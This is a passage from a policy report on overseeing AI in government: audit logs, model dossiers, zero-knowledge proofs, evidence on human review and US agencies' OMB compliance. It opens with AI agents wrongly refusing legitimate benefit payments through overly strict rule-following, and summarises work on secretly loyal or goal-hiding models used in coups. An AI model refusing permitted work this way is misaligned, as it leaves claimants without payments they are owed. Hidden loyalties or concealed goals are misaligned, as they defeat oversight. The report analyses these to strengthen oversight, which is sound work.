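### Mistaken refusals and legal loopholes

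A system that refuses too readily can also do harm. If an AI agent ran DWP's benefit advances and read the evidence rules strictly, one missing document might lead it to refuse to pay somebody who had no money for food. An experienced official might accept other proof. Legislators often write laws expecting officials to enforce them selectively, and participants at the 2025 workshop worried that automated compliance would apply rarely enforced rules in ways legislators never intended.

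Refusals could be discriminatory too. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a model that learns that men commit more violent crime, and then refuses a man's request it would have granted a woman. One remedy would be to send every refusal to a named official, who could authorise the action and record the reasons. This would make mistakes easier to correct, but it would also let a government that wanted to break the law override the refusal.

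Strict obedience to the law would not prevent every abuse either. As O'Keefe accepts, an action that exploits a gap in the law is legal by definition, so requiring a system to follow the law would not make it refuse. A system might assemble a detailed profile of a government critic from data an agency had lawfully bought. This is partly why O'Keefe now also wants Congress to approve the most sensitive deployments one at a time.

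### Forethought's argument about coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers a more extreme danger from AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, well beyond the systems of early 2025. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal only to them. Developers could build in a secret loyalty that tests fail to detect, or a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves.

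In one scenario, a military hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never make clear which comes first. The robots therefore carry out some illegal orders, although the developers could truthfully say they had trained them to obey the law.

Forethought recommends more than written rules on legitimate use. It wants several independent groups to try to make the models break the rules, and auditors to examine the models, their training data and the training code for secret loyalties. Security should prevent even a company's senior executives from using a version without safeguards. Governments should buy military AI from several providers and make sure no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. Both the executive and the legislature would need technical staff to oversee the developers.

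Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but thinks that no one person could remove government oversight or technically enforced terms of service. That seems too optimistic about the terms of service. A government can change suppliers, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, and technical enforcement would give a supplier the kind of control that the Pentagon objected to. The argument also rests mainly on scenarios and on laboratory demonstrations of models that hide their goals until they can act on them. These are good evidence that such a coup is possible, but little evidence of how likely it is.

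### What a usable log contains

The case-level logs that an auditor needs must cover more than a system's final answer. As *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) points out, nobody can tell from an answer whether an agent checked its authorisation, limited the data it opened or applied the required safeguards along the way. A usable log would have at least these fields:

| Field | What an auditor could check |
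|---|---|
| Input | Whether the system used only data it was allowed to use |
| Output | What it recommended, including any score |
| Model version | Whether the agency had tested and approved that version |
| User | Whether the person had the necessary authority and training |
| Action taken | What the agency did to the person concerned, and when |
| Override | Who departed from the output, and why |

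For an agent, the log should also include each intermediate step, such as every database it searched. In DWP's case, the reviewer does not know that a model made the referral, so the department would have to link the model's output to the reviewer's decision afterwards. An auditor could then see how often reviewers approve flagged requests, without DWP showing the reviewers the score.

The agency is usually the best body to keep the log, because government contracts often forbid the supplier to retain any data. But an agency that holds the only copy could quietly edit it. A hash chain makes such edits easier to detect. Each log entry includes a hash of the entry before it, which is a short digital fingerprint that changes if that earlier entry is altered even slightly. Altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on, because the entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in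 the next one.

The agency could still rewrite the whole chain, so an outside body such as the national audit office should receive the latest fingerprint every day. That body would not need to see the cases. A hash chain also cannot show that the agency left out an entry. To find missing entries, an auditor would have to compare the log with a separate record, such as the list of payments.

These logs would also record officials' work. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) suggests monitoring how often each official rejects the system's recommendation and whether approvals come too quickly for anyone to have read the file. This could expose reviewers who approve everything, but managers could use the same data to discipline slow staff. Staff who knew about the monitoring might also reject a few recommendations at random to look independent.

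Worse, a government that wanted to find disloyal officials could search the log for those who had refused to act. This would weaken the human check that supporters of built-in rules want to preserve. A rule could limit the damage by letting auditors see names but showing managers only totals, unless an auditor had found a specific problem.

### Federal records and automatic flags

Forethought proposes that US agencies keep comprehensive logs of their AI use and that the law designate these logs as federal records, which agencies cannot destroy at will. It also proposes that systems automatically flag suspicious AI behaviour to an oversight body, such as a congressional committee or a court like the one that approves foreign intelligence surveillance.

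It argues that AI should be easier to audit than people because it "thinks out loud" and creates records as it works, which other AI systems could read much faster than human auditors could. Logs of a system's actions do make auditing easier, but a model's account of its reasons is less reliable. Caputo points out that language models can give plausible explanations that do not reflect what drove a decision. An automatic flag should therefore depend mainly on what the system did, such as opening a file without authorisation.

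Somebody would also have to choose the threshold for a flag. If it were too low, a committee with a small staff would receive thousands of false alarms, and if the executive set it, the committee might receive no flags.

The National Archives, which oversees federal records, takes a narrower approach than Forethought. Its August 2026 guidance states that using AI does not automatically create a federal record and that there is no "one size fits all" way to decide what to preserve (Graham 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). This is reasonable when an official uses a chatbot to tidy up an email, but when a system helps decide benefit claims, an agency could conclude that some of the material an auditor would want is not a record. A statute could prevent this by making the log a record whenever the system affects a decision about a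 person, and leaving other uses to the Archives' guidance.

### A standing file on each system

Case logs do not explain how an agency chose a system or what it knew about the system's faults. To cover this, Caputo proposes a "Model and System Dossier", a file that an agency would have to keep on any AI it relies on to make rules or decide cases. It would cover:

- what the system is for, and how much a human reviewer can and does depart from it
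- where its data came from
- how well it performs, including for different groups of people
- how testers tried to make it fail, and what they found
- how the agency will notice if its performance declines
- what explanations it can give for a decision
- every change to the system, with the reasons
- which officials are responsible for it
- what the supplier must disclose and what it may keep secret.

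Much of this overlaps with OMB's impact assessment. The difference is that Caputo's file would be part of the administrative record, the set of documents a court examines when somebody challenges an agency's decision. A claimant could argue, for instance, that the agency had ignored a known fault. If the agency had kept a proper file and obtained independent verification, the court would give "deference to audit", presuming that the technical side of the decision was reasonable. The claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw. But the quality of the audit would be very important, because a careless one could protect a bad system.

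If an update significantly affected outcomes, the system's reasoning or particular groups, the agency would have to revise the file, give notice and explain the expected effect. DWP's retraining of its advances model would probably qualify if the new version noticeably changed how many people in each age group it flagged, but a security fix would not. Caputo would have agencies define thresholds for changes in outcomes in advance, which should prevent some arguments about which changes count.

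The obvious drawback is more paperwork. Caputo answers that an agency can reuse one audit across many decisions, so the cost of oversight should grow more slowly than the systems' complexity. If audit costs instead rise in step with complexity, Caputo says, the file becomes another layer of procedure and the proposal fails.

### Proving a property without revealing the model

Agencies and suppliers often have reasons to keep a model secret. DWP, for example, does not want to help fraudsters. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, built a system that uses such proofs to audit AI. Applied to a government agency, it would work roughly like this:

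1. The agency and the auditor agree on a statement, such as "the approved model produced this score from approved data".
2. The agency gives the auditor a fingerprint of the model and another of the approved data. Neither reveals the contents.
3. Software converts the model's calculation into a long series of additions and multiplications, called a circuit. It uses lookup tables for operations that do not fit this form.
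4. The agency runs the calculation and generates a short proof that it followed the circuit.
5. The auditor's software checks the proof against the fingerprints and accepts or rejects it.

The agency proves that it knows a secret *w* for which *C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*, where *C* is the circuit, *x* is the input the auditor can see, *y* is the result and *w* contains the hidden model and data. Many of these methods encode the calculation as a polynomial and check its value at a few points. Two different polynomials of limited degree agree at relatively few points, so a false calculation would almost certainly fail the check.

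Generating proofs takes a lot of computation. For a very simple model with 110 parameters, Scaramuzza and colleagues needed about 0.6 seconds to generate a proof, more than 100,000 times as long as running the model. Checking the proof took about 0.14 seconds. An image model with 3.5 million parameters took nearly eight seconds per proof. Large language models have billions of parameters, so full proofs for them would be much harder. An agency could prove only a random sample of decisions and record the rest in a hash chain. This would take less computation but give weaker assurance about any one case.

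The method's most serious limitation is what Scaramuzza and colleagues call the "deployment integrity gap". The proof applies only to the model whose fingerprint the auditor holds, but the agency might be running a different one on real cases. Similarly, Volkswagen's cars ran software that behaved differently during emissions tests. To close the gap, the auditor would also need evidence from the live service, such as signed records of which model the agency loaded or secure hardware that confirms which model is running.

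A proof also covers only the statement the parties chose. Britain's IMA had to see classified material before it was satisfied that nationality was not a risk factor in DWP's model. In principle, DWP could prove to anyone that the model does not take nationality as an input. But another input, such as a claimant's address history, might act as a substitute for nationality. The proof could not show that the data about a claimant was true or that a reviewer had read the file, either. Claimants and campaign groups, who have no legal right to inspect the model, would gain more from the method than an audit office that has that right.

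### Who can change the rules

The people who build these protections into a system can also remove them. A developer could retrain a law-following model to obey one minister, or change the settings that control what the log records. Fingerprints and change logs would help an auditor notice these changes, but would not stop the new version from running. If the developer had built in a secret loyalty from the start, the auditor would have no suspicious change to find.

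One precaution is to require approval from more than one party. Forethought suggests this for the use of autonomous weapons, and a statute could extend it to changes in a system's rules, so that neither the agency nor the supplier could make them alone. O'Keefe and colleagues also raise the possibility of AI chips that run only agents certified as law-following. Such chips would prevent a minister from simply switching to an obedient model, but whoever issued the certificates could decide which systems were available to the government. The chips would add little protection if the minister could appoint and dismiss the certifier.

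## Does human review work as a safeguard?

Whoever controls an AI system can change its built-in rules, which is one reason nearly every binding regime also requires a person to check the system's output. OMB asks US agencies for "suitable" human oversight, and the EU's AI Act requires overseers with competence and authority. These rules rest on the assumption that reviewers will usually notice and correct wrong recommendations. Researchers have tested that assumption on judges, caseworkers and other professionals, with mostly discouraging results.

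### Green's objection

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills and other policy documents that call for human judgement when an algorithm produces a decision. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and 7 ask for "meaningful" human input.

Green thinks all of these approaches fail. An agency can get around a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having somebody click "approve". Discretion does little good if people override the algorithm in the wrong cases. None of the policies that ask for "meaningful" oversight defines it, though they generally expect reviewers to understand the algorithm, weigh all the relevant information and have the authority to disagree. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others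 in which training did not eliminate automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine and check less. The job itself is also badly conceived, because agencies often adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff and then expect the same staff to catch its mistakes.

Green also argues that a promise of human review makes a doubtful system easier to adopt and gives its owners somebody to blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. But the investigators had not chosen the system, which the chief admitted was wrong 96% of the time. Promises of human review can also reassure readers of public registers. According to one register, caseworkers had the final say over an algorithm's advice on benefits. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026)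 calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance".

Green would replace this with "institutional oversight", which works roughly as follows:

1. The agency asks whether the use is acceptable at all. Green suggests that some uses, such as facial recognition by police, may deserve a ban however accurate they are.
2. It justifies the algorithm in writing, with tests of accuracy and fairness. The more a decision depends on discretion about an individual, the weaker the case for an algorithm.
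3. It tests people working with the algorithm, ideally members of the public first and then the staff who would use it. If the tests do not show that people can do the oversight and that decisions improve, the agency does not adopt the system.
4. It publishes the justification and gets approval from the public or an elected body, such as a city council.
5. After launch, it keeps monitoring how staff use the algorithm, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

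The third step is the most original, since in 2021 Green found no policy that required agencies to test reviewers together with the algorithm before deployment. OMB's requirement for testing before deployment could cover the reviewer as well as the model, but an agency could easily read it as covering only the model. Green accepts that better design might improve human review, but says that how much it would help is an open empirical question, which later experiments have partly answered.

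### Deference to the machine

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone and got 49% right. The others saw suggestions that appeared to come from a chatbot, and the researchers set the accuracy of these suggestions at between 53% and 100%. Caseworkers with the most accurate suggestions scored 27 percentage points higher than the control group.

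However, wrong suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate. On the 35 questions where some participants saw a wrong suggestion, caseworkers without a chatbot got 38% right, while those who saw the wrong suggestion got less than 20%. On the easiest questions, accuracy fell from 75% to about 30%, so many caseworkers probably abandoned an answer they would have got right alone. These caseworkers advise claimants and do not decide claims. Over a third also failed an attention check, but officials with a long queue may not be any more attentive.

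People may also defer to an algorithm because it protects them from blame. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared bail decisions that judges made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright attributes this to judges being less exposed if a decision turns out badly after they followed the recommendation. If so, formal authority to overrule a system is not enough when reviewers alone would take the blame for a mistaken override.

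Time pressure could have a similar effect. *Routinized Deference* (2025) compares US child protection agencies before and after they adopted screening algorithms, using national case data from 2010 to 2023. The number of investigations did not rise, but the share that confirmed maltreatment fell substantially. The paper attributes this to busy staff defaulting to the algorithm's recommendation. This is plausible, but the data cannot show what staff were thinking when they read a score.

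People do not always defer to algorithms. *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* (2021) found no automation bias in three Dutch experiments. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews a laboratory experiment in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

### Selective use of advice

A reviewer who often disagrees with an AI system is not necessarily a good safeguard. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some worked alone, and others received recommendations from one of two AI systems. The "fair" system ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" one used both and favoured men and Germans.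 The researchers told participants that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were just as likely to follow the generic system, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. Without AI they somewhat favoured women, but with the generic system they discriminated against women. But even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Their own preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices as much with AI as without it. The choices were artificial and worth only a few euros, but the participants were experienced professionals, and the researchers had warned them about the bias.

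Public officials also follow algorithmic advice selectively. In Kentucky, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The tool was meant to reform bail, but it increased racial disparities and did not increase the number of releases. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues read transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded middling scores but paid attention to extreme ones. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (2026), Arni and Körtner gave caseworkers in public employment agencies predictions of how long each job seeker would stay unemployed, to shift effort towards people at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers changed their behaviour,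 but not in the intended way.

The most detailed evidence on overrides comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city where cases reached judges more or less at random. For each judge, the paper estimated how many defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm had released the same share of people. For 90% of the judges, overrides led to worse results than the algorithm would have produced, and nearly 70% of all judges would have done better by overriding at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and rearrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

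### Errors that reviewers do not notice

Some reviewers miss errors even though they neither defer to the machine nor pick the advice that suits them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants reviewed an AI agent's work, which contained "silent" defects that produced no visible failure. Those who missed a defect were often highly confident, and they remained so after seeing the previous round's outcome. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a visible failure makes people vigilant only briefly.

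Professional experience does not solve this. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos showed education experts identical student work with a deliberately inaccurate score, labelled as either a person's or an AI's, and let them revise it. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised scores were 22% further from the objective rating if the label was AI rather than human. Gosciak's team also found almost no correlation (0.04) between how accurate caseworkers thought their chatbot was and how accurate it was.

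The remedy depends on how the review fails. An agency might reduce reviewers' deference to the system by hiding its recommendation until they have decided. It could compare overrides across groups of claimants to see whether reviewers follow the recommendations selectively. Neither measure would help a reviewer who cannot recognise an error and so needs more time, better evidence or a different task.

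### When review helped

Some evidence is more favourable to human review. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In some cases but not others, the judge received an algorithm's recommendation on whether to require cash bail. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, but the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge. In particular, it would have required cash bail from more people who would have behaved well without it.

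This result and the one from the mid-Atlantic city can both be right, because the two teams measured different things. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so their comparison would not have counted general harshness against the algorithm. In Dane County, much of the problem with the algorithm's recommendations was that they were too harsh. A reviewer can therefore protect people from a system that is too strict without being any better than the system at telling one case from another.

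Review also helps when the reviewer has relevant information that the algorithm lacks. Angelova and colleagues found that the best judges used information outside the algorithm's data, such as a defendant's mental health or finances. The weaker judges also had such information, but they overreacted to dramatic recent cases and gave weight to details that predicted little. The researchers suggest teaching judges which outside facts matter, which is more specific than general training about automation bias.

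Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomised whether child protection staff who allocate investigations could use an algorithm. Staff with access examined other information in the file more closely. Child injuries fell by 29%, and the agency's surveillance of Black children decreased. This is strong evidence that a tool can help people decide, but weaker evidence that people can catch the tool's mistakes, because the study compared staff with and without the algorithm and did not test the algorithm alone.

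Time probably matters as well. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, asked eight officials in Colorado to draft follow-up questions on old unemployment claims, with an AI assistant in some weeks and without it in others. Across 788 drafts, the assistant saved an average of four seconds and made no clear difference to quality. In 105 blind comparisons, quality reviewers preferred the officials' unaided drafts 56% of the time and the questions the state had originally sent 26% of the time. One possible reason is that the officials in the trial had no backlog, though they may also have been more skilled than average, or more careful because researchers were watching.

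That result is a problem for Green's proposal, because if staff do better work in a trial than in their normal jobs, a test before deployment will overstate how well they will oversee the system afterwards. Habits can also change later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Kentucky's judges at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. An agency would need to repeat the test under normal workloads.

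How a system presents its advice can also make errors easier to catch. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people chose the legal provision that applied to illegal online content. When the AI was wrong, "evaluative" assistance, which helps people weigh the options instead of defending one answer, raised the share of correct choices by 28 percentage points compared with conventional explanations. Another option is to collect human and machine judgements separately and then combine them. *How Ensembling AI and Public Managers Improves Decision-Making* tested this on assessments of 2,000 real job candidates and found that it may reduce ethnic bias.

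DWP already follows part of this advice by hiding the model's score from its reviewers. They might still guess that they received a request because something looked suspicious, but they also review a control group of other requests, which should make them less sure. Whether they have enough time for each file depends on staffing.

### Too few people to review

At a conference in Washington in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He said that after cutbacks "we just don't have the resources anymore", and that the department would have to let AI tools do the work and report back.

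Rojas's conditions were that AI agents should have minimal privileges and a minimal role, and should run without a person only where the agency manages risk well, has analysed its networks and monitors them continuously. These conditions suit IT operations, where an agency can restrict what a program can access. They would protect a claimant whom an AI system had wrongly refused less well, because the system would have stayed within its permissions. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop.

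Human review requires enough staff to handle the caseload. An agency that receives *C* recommendations a day needs *C* × *m* / (60 × *h*) reviewers, where *m* is the number of minutes each review takes and *h* is the number of hours a day each reviewer has for reviewing. With 2,000 recommendations a day and six hours per reviewer, the agency needs about 5.6 reviewers for every minute a review takes.

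| Time per case | Cases per reviewer per day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 37 seconds | 583 | 4 |
| 5 minutes | 72 | 28 |
| 15 minutes | 24 | 84 |
| 30 minutes | 12 | 167 |

The shortest time is roughly how long the caseworkers in Gosciak's study took to answer one multiple-choice question. Five minutes is at the upper end of the range for the quickest claims in Colorado, where officials were only drafting questions. Reading a claimant's evidence and giving reasons could easily take 15 minutes.

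If the agency employs 84 reviewers and loses a quarter of them, the remaining 63 can either give each case about 11 minutes or keep to 15 minutes and let the backlog grow by 488 cases a day. A manager under pressure will probably choose the shorter review, and the agency would still comply with a rule that requires only "human review."

The agency could instead review only the riskiest cases. Checking 10% of cases at 15 minutes each would take nine reviewers. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a version of this for food stamps. A caseworker decides first, so the AI can't influence that initial judgement. A language model then checks the file for mistakes, and a person reviews the cases it flags.

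But the simulation assumes that human reviewers correct 80% of the errors they see. If the flags caught 70% of all errors, a figure chosen here for illustration, reviewers would correct 56% of all errors. If they corrected only half of the errors they saw, that would fall to 35%. An agency that replaced universal review with flags would need to measure both the share of errors flagged and the share of those that reviewers correct, and to check some unflagged cases at random.

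### What a rule would have to measure

Regulators often look at how frequently reviewers disagree with the system. Green notes that European data protection authorities and the British regulator treat very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. A reviewer who never disagrees in thousands of cases deserves investigation, but disagreement alone does not show that the review is effective. Angelova and colleagues found that the best and worst judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates.

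An invented example shows how this can happen. Two reviewers each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and each overrides 100.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 45 of 50 (90%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 55 of 950 (5.8%) | 95 of 950 (10%) |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 2.85 | 0 |

Sensitivity measures how well a reviewer tells flawed recommendations from sound ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies this measure to AI overseers and separates it from the "criterion", which is how much evidence of a problem an overseer needs before rejecting something. The formula is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of wrong recommendations the reviewer rejects, *F* is the share of correct ones the reviewer rejects, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve.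 Reviewer B does no better than choosing at random. A manager who demanded more overrides could change B's criterion without improving B's sensitivity.

Even Reviewer A may increase the number of wrong decisions. If every override of a correct recommendation produces a wrong decision, A leaves 60 wrong decisions, compared with 50 without review. A's work may still be worthwhile if the errors A catches are wrongful refusals and the errors A introduces are small overpayments. A rule should therefore require separate figures for each kind of mistake.

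An agency usually does not know which recommendations are wrong, so to test its reviewers it has to plant errors. It can add altered copies of old cases to the reviewers' queue, along with correct ones, and count how many of each they reject. A test with few cases gives only a rough estimate. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 planted errors scores 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Combined results for a whole team would be more reliable and less tempting to use against one person.

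Alongside planted errors, a rule could require the agency to record:

- the time reviewers spend on each case
- how often people who have not seen the recommendation would disagree with it
- what happens after an override, including the results of appeals
- all of these figures by group of claimants, where the data allow it.

A low override rate might mean that the system is good, that reviewers defer to it, or that they make the same mistakes it does. Comparing the rate with how often people disagree with the system when they have not seen its recommendation shows how far the recommendation influences them. In Dane County, the judge's decision differed from the algorithm's in 30.1% of cases when the judge had not seen the recommendation and 24.5% when the judge had, a drop of 5.6 percentage points.

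DWP could produce some of these figures from its existing process. It could compare refusals among flagged requests with refusals in the control group, which would show whether the model finds more requests that staff judge to be fraudulent. To learn whether staff judge them correctly, it would have to plant requests with known answers and withdraw them before they triggered a payment.

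## Do agencies follow the rules that bind them?

OMB's basic requirement is that agencies complete the seven minimum practices for each high-impact system or stop using it. Planting errors to test reviewers goes beyond this requirement. In 2026, some agencies complied fully and others in part. Several had published nothing by the deadline, and a few removed systems from the high-impact category, so the requirement no longer applied to those systems.

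### The deadline of 3 April 2026

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply by 3 April and looked at the inventories they had published. Its article, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, gives results for 15 named agencies.

| Agency | Position soon after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Said every practice was in place; listed one high-impact use |
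| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrew four others |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but listed two practices as unfinished |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; gave no information on appeals for its two other high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Reclassified one use; had not finished the practices for its one deployed high-impact use |
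| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| General Services Administration | Published an inventory without risk levels |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Had identified no high-impact uses |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Did not reply and had published no update |

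Of the 15 agencies reporters picked, only Labor and Veterans Affairs claimed full compliance without an obvious gap in their own inventories. This result can't be treated as a compliance rate for the federal government, because the reporters had no reason to pick the 15 at random.

Veterans Affairs had by far the most to do, with 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. The department retired four other high-impact uses or moved them back to the pre-deployment stage, so the practices no longer applied to them. This is one of the two results OMB wanted, although a system moved back to pre-deployment may be deployed again.

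The Department of Energy kept using two Microsoft products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, but relabeled them as not high-impact. The new label may well be correct, since an office assistant that drafts emails is unlikely to be a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. The department did not answer FedScoop's questions. It also recorded one of the very few waivers, which excuses a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. But the department had classified that tool as not high-impact, so it needed no waiver. Whoever completed the entry may have been unsure how the rules fit together.

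The missing information mattered most at Homeland Security. Its agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and search a database for a biometric match. The department also uses AI to sort tips and review data from mobile devices. Part of the government, including this department, had been shut down for more than 50 days, which might excuse some delay, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, rejected that excuse because everyone had known the deadline in advance. Quinn Anex-Ries, who had also criticised the hiring guidance, pointed out that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024. Homeland Security updated its inventory later in the year.

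### What the inventory entries can prove

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the agencies themselves. Veterans Affairs, for example, filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 AI uses. An answer in the field for independent review doesn't prove that a review took place, and an outsider would need to read the review to know whether the reviewer was independent or found anything wrong.

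Inventory entries that count against an agency are easier to believe. NASA's spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the monitoring protocols as still in progress and the independent review as incomplete. The State Department similarly left entries on appeals blank. Neither agency had much to gain by falsely reporting work as unfinished. Publishing the inventories has some value even without an auditor, because reporters can compare what an agency tells the press with what its staff wrote down.

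Inspectors general can go further, since they can ask for the documents behind an entry. Three of them did so in 2026.

### Three inspectors general check the paperwork

The most detailed of the three reviews is the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026). Two news reports cover the others. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) describes a review of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) describes one of the Small Business Administration (SBA).

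| | Agriculture Department | IRS | SBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | May 2026 | September 2026 | September 2026 |
| Form | Inspection | Inspector general's report | Management advisory |
| What the watchdog examined | All 82 operational uses, and eight more closely | Documents for five uses; interviews with managers and data scientists | Progress on OMB's requirements, including an unlisted pilot |
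| Criteria | OMB's memorandum, federal law and the department's own IT rules | OMB's risk management requirements and the documentation of data checks | OMB's AI directives |
| Agency's response | Agreed to four recommendations | Agreed to the recommendations | Agreed to six recommendations |

All three watchdogs depended on the agency having a complete list of its AI. Agriculture compiles its list by asking staff once a year to report the AI they are responsible for. The inspectors concluded that they could not verify that the list was complete or accurate, and warned of "shadow AI", meaning tools that employees use without the IT department's approval. They still marked the department as compliant with OMB's yearly inventory requirement, because it had published an inventory. Both judgements are fair, because the requirement is to publish a list, and a department can meet it even if the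 list cannot be verified.

The SBA published no inventory of its AI uses from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government IT. Its first inventory appeared in March 2026 and listed seven uses, which officials described as far from full implementation. FedScoop reports that the agency had already deployed a machine-learning tool against fraud in pandemic loan programmes in 2021, and has since discontinued it. The inspector general then found that the new inventory omitted a pilot project to combat fraud in the same loans. The SBA had signed a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir in January 2026 for what contract documents called a fraud prevention pilot. OMB's guidance requires agencies to include pilots in their inventories.

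The IRS keeps a longer list, but the public can't see most of it. GAO counted 126 active uses in June 2025, of which 65 were too sensitive to publish or were exempt as research. The remaining 61 match the number listed for the IRS in the Treasury Department's public inventory, according to FedScoop. This suggests the count is right, but it doesn't show whether staff reported every use. GAO recommended that the IRS make its instructions clearer so that every use reaches the inventory, according to Accounting Today's *IRS AI projects fall by the wayside due to staff cuts*. GAO also recommended a proper quality check on the entries, and the IRS agreed to both recommendations.

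The next step is to decide which uses are high-impact. At Agriculture, the inspectors picked eight uses whose descriptions suggested a significant effect on rights, services, safety or infrastructure, and asked for evidence that somebody had assessed them. The chief information officer's staff had not performed or documented the required reviews. Because the inspectors chose the eight by judgement, their finding can't be used to estimate a percentage for all 82 uses. But assessment mattered most for these eight, so the finding is more serious than it would be for a random eight. The SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses.

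The IRS could produce testing documents for only one of the five uses. Managers said their staff had checked that the data was good enough and suited to the purpose, and the inspector general's interviews supported this. So the IRS may have done much of the work and failed only to write it down. That is a smaller failing than skipping the checks, but without records the next team can't repeat the checks and an auditor can't judge them. The IRS also had yet to complete impact assessments for high-impact systems already in use.

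Agriculture's problem was larger and had less to do with AI. Its own regulations require every IT system to have an authorisation to operate, in which a senior official formally accepts the system's security risks. Of the 82 AI uses, 73 had no authorisation before they went into operation. Two of the other nine lacked the required paperwork, so only seven, or about 9%, were in order. The department adopted this rule in 2014, so the novelty of AI policy doesn't explain the failures. GovExec's *USDA is using AI, but doesn’t have the required controls* (2026) mentions estimates of corn and soybean yields among the uses. A crop forecast is unlikely to violate anyone's rights, but an insecure program can still expose any data it has access to.

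The inspectors also marked Agriculture as non-compliant with the minimum practices due on 3 April. Although they had finished their fieldwork in March, they discussed the results with officials on 23 April, after the deadline had passed, and the department agreed with the finding.

All three agencies usually responded by agreeing, but agreement commits an agency to little until someone checks. Agriculture promised to introduce a checklist for all IT purchases by 30 June, to require an impact assessment template for every AI use by 30 September, and to update its policies and adopt a new authorisation process by 31 December. The IRS promised to complete impact assessments for deployed high-impact systems as of November, seven months after OMB's deadline. The SBA's deputy chief information officer, Douglas Robertson, acknowledged that the agency had not met every requirement and said it was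 working on the necessary structures.

None of the four recommendations to the Department of Agriculture called for switching off a system. The duty to stop applies only to high-impact AI, and the department had not established which of its systems were high-impact, so nobody could say which ones it had to stop using.

### Leaving the high-impact category

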